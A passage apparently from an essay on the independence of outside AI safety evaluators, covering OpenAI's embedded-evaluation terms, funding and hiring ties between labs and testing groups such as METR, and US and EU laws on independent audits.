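OpenAI's critics focus on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that staff "help you find your blind spots".

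Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore be involved before an engineer outside the approved group could explain to Apollo that a manager had hidden a problem. After OpenAI's three dismissals that autumn, few employees are likely to try. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, wrote that Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

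OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with them, said that assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the claims being tested. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally.

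Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good choices and is glad that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. He also thinks the programme plainly falls short of what Altman promised, and hopes OpenAI will use it as a step towards something better. Judging by the published terms, both his praise and his criticism seem fair. A company may have good security reasons for starting with six weeks and a list of approved contacts, but it should not describe this as employee-like access.

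Apollo Research, which accepted OpenAI's terms, had listed similar dangers in advance. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo's right to describe the restrictions it works under should at least let the public judge whether this has happened.

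### Money and careers

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets this standard. By its own account, it is funded by donations, accepts no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it does take large amounts of free tokens, the units by which companies charge for the use of their models.

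Gyges points out that these tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR cannot spend them on salaries, so they are a weaker temptation than cash. They could still create dependence, because METR can't easily measure AI models without access to them.

Donations can also link testers to developers. Gyges traces ten million dollars of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. This indirect link gives METR no obvious reason to favour Anthropic in a particular report, but it suggests that the field has few sources of money.

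By contrast, OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered all outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, and that payment never depended on the result. Some assessors declined payment. Refusing money protects an evaluator's reputation, but it leaves the work to groups with generous donors, and Transluce's staff have to finish in six weeks what a paid team might do in six months. None of these arrangements uses a central payment pool like the one in Gujarat, which would let evaluators earn a fee without depending on the company for it.

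A developer can also offer to buy the testing firm. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable outside OpenAI. A price like that is far larger than any fee for an evaluation, so owners of a testing company who hope for such an offer have reason to impress the developer. They may do so by finding flaws or by being easy to work with.

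People also move between these organisations. Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in while at Redwood Research, now works for METR. So does Tom Cunningham, the researcher who had left OpenAI and accused it of holding back unwelcome work. Former employees know where a company keeps its records and which questions to ask, but some of them hold grudges or have friends there. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Waiting periods reduce the problem but make testers harder to find, since few people have the skills and most of those who do have worked in the industry.

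### What the law requires

Almost everything described so far is voluntary. In September 2026 AI companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company that signs a pledge can still choose its evaluators and set their terms.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits remove one weakness of voluntary testing, which is that a company can keep quiet about whether it took place. However, an auditor may satisfy the law by checking procedures, without attacking anything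 as a red team would.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, including by adversarial testing, but does not require them to use outsiders. Companies that sign a July 2025 code of practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if a reasonable search finds nobody qualified. The second exception could become a loophole while evaluators are scarce. The act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model and to appoint independent experts to do so.

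In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft had one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take eighteen months to start. These evaluators would resemble Amodei's bank supervisors more than METR does, because a company could not choose or dismiss them. The government would first have to find them, and the difficulty of finding such people was one reason the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff did not favor a federal team of mock attackers in 2003.
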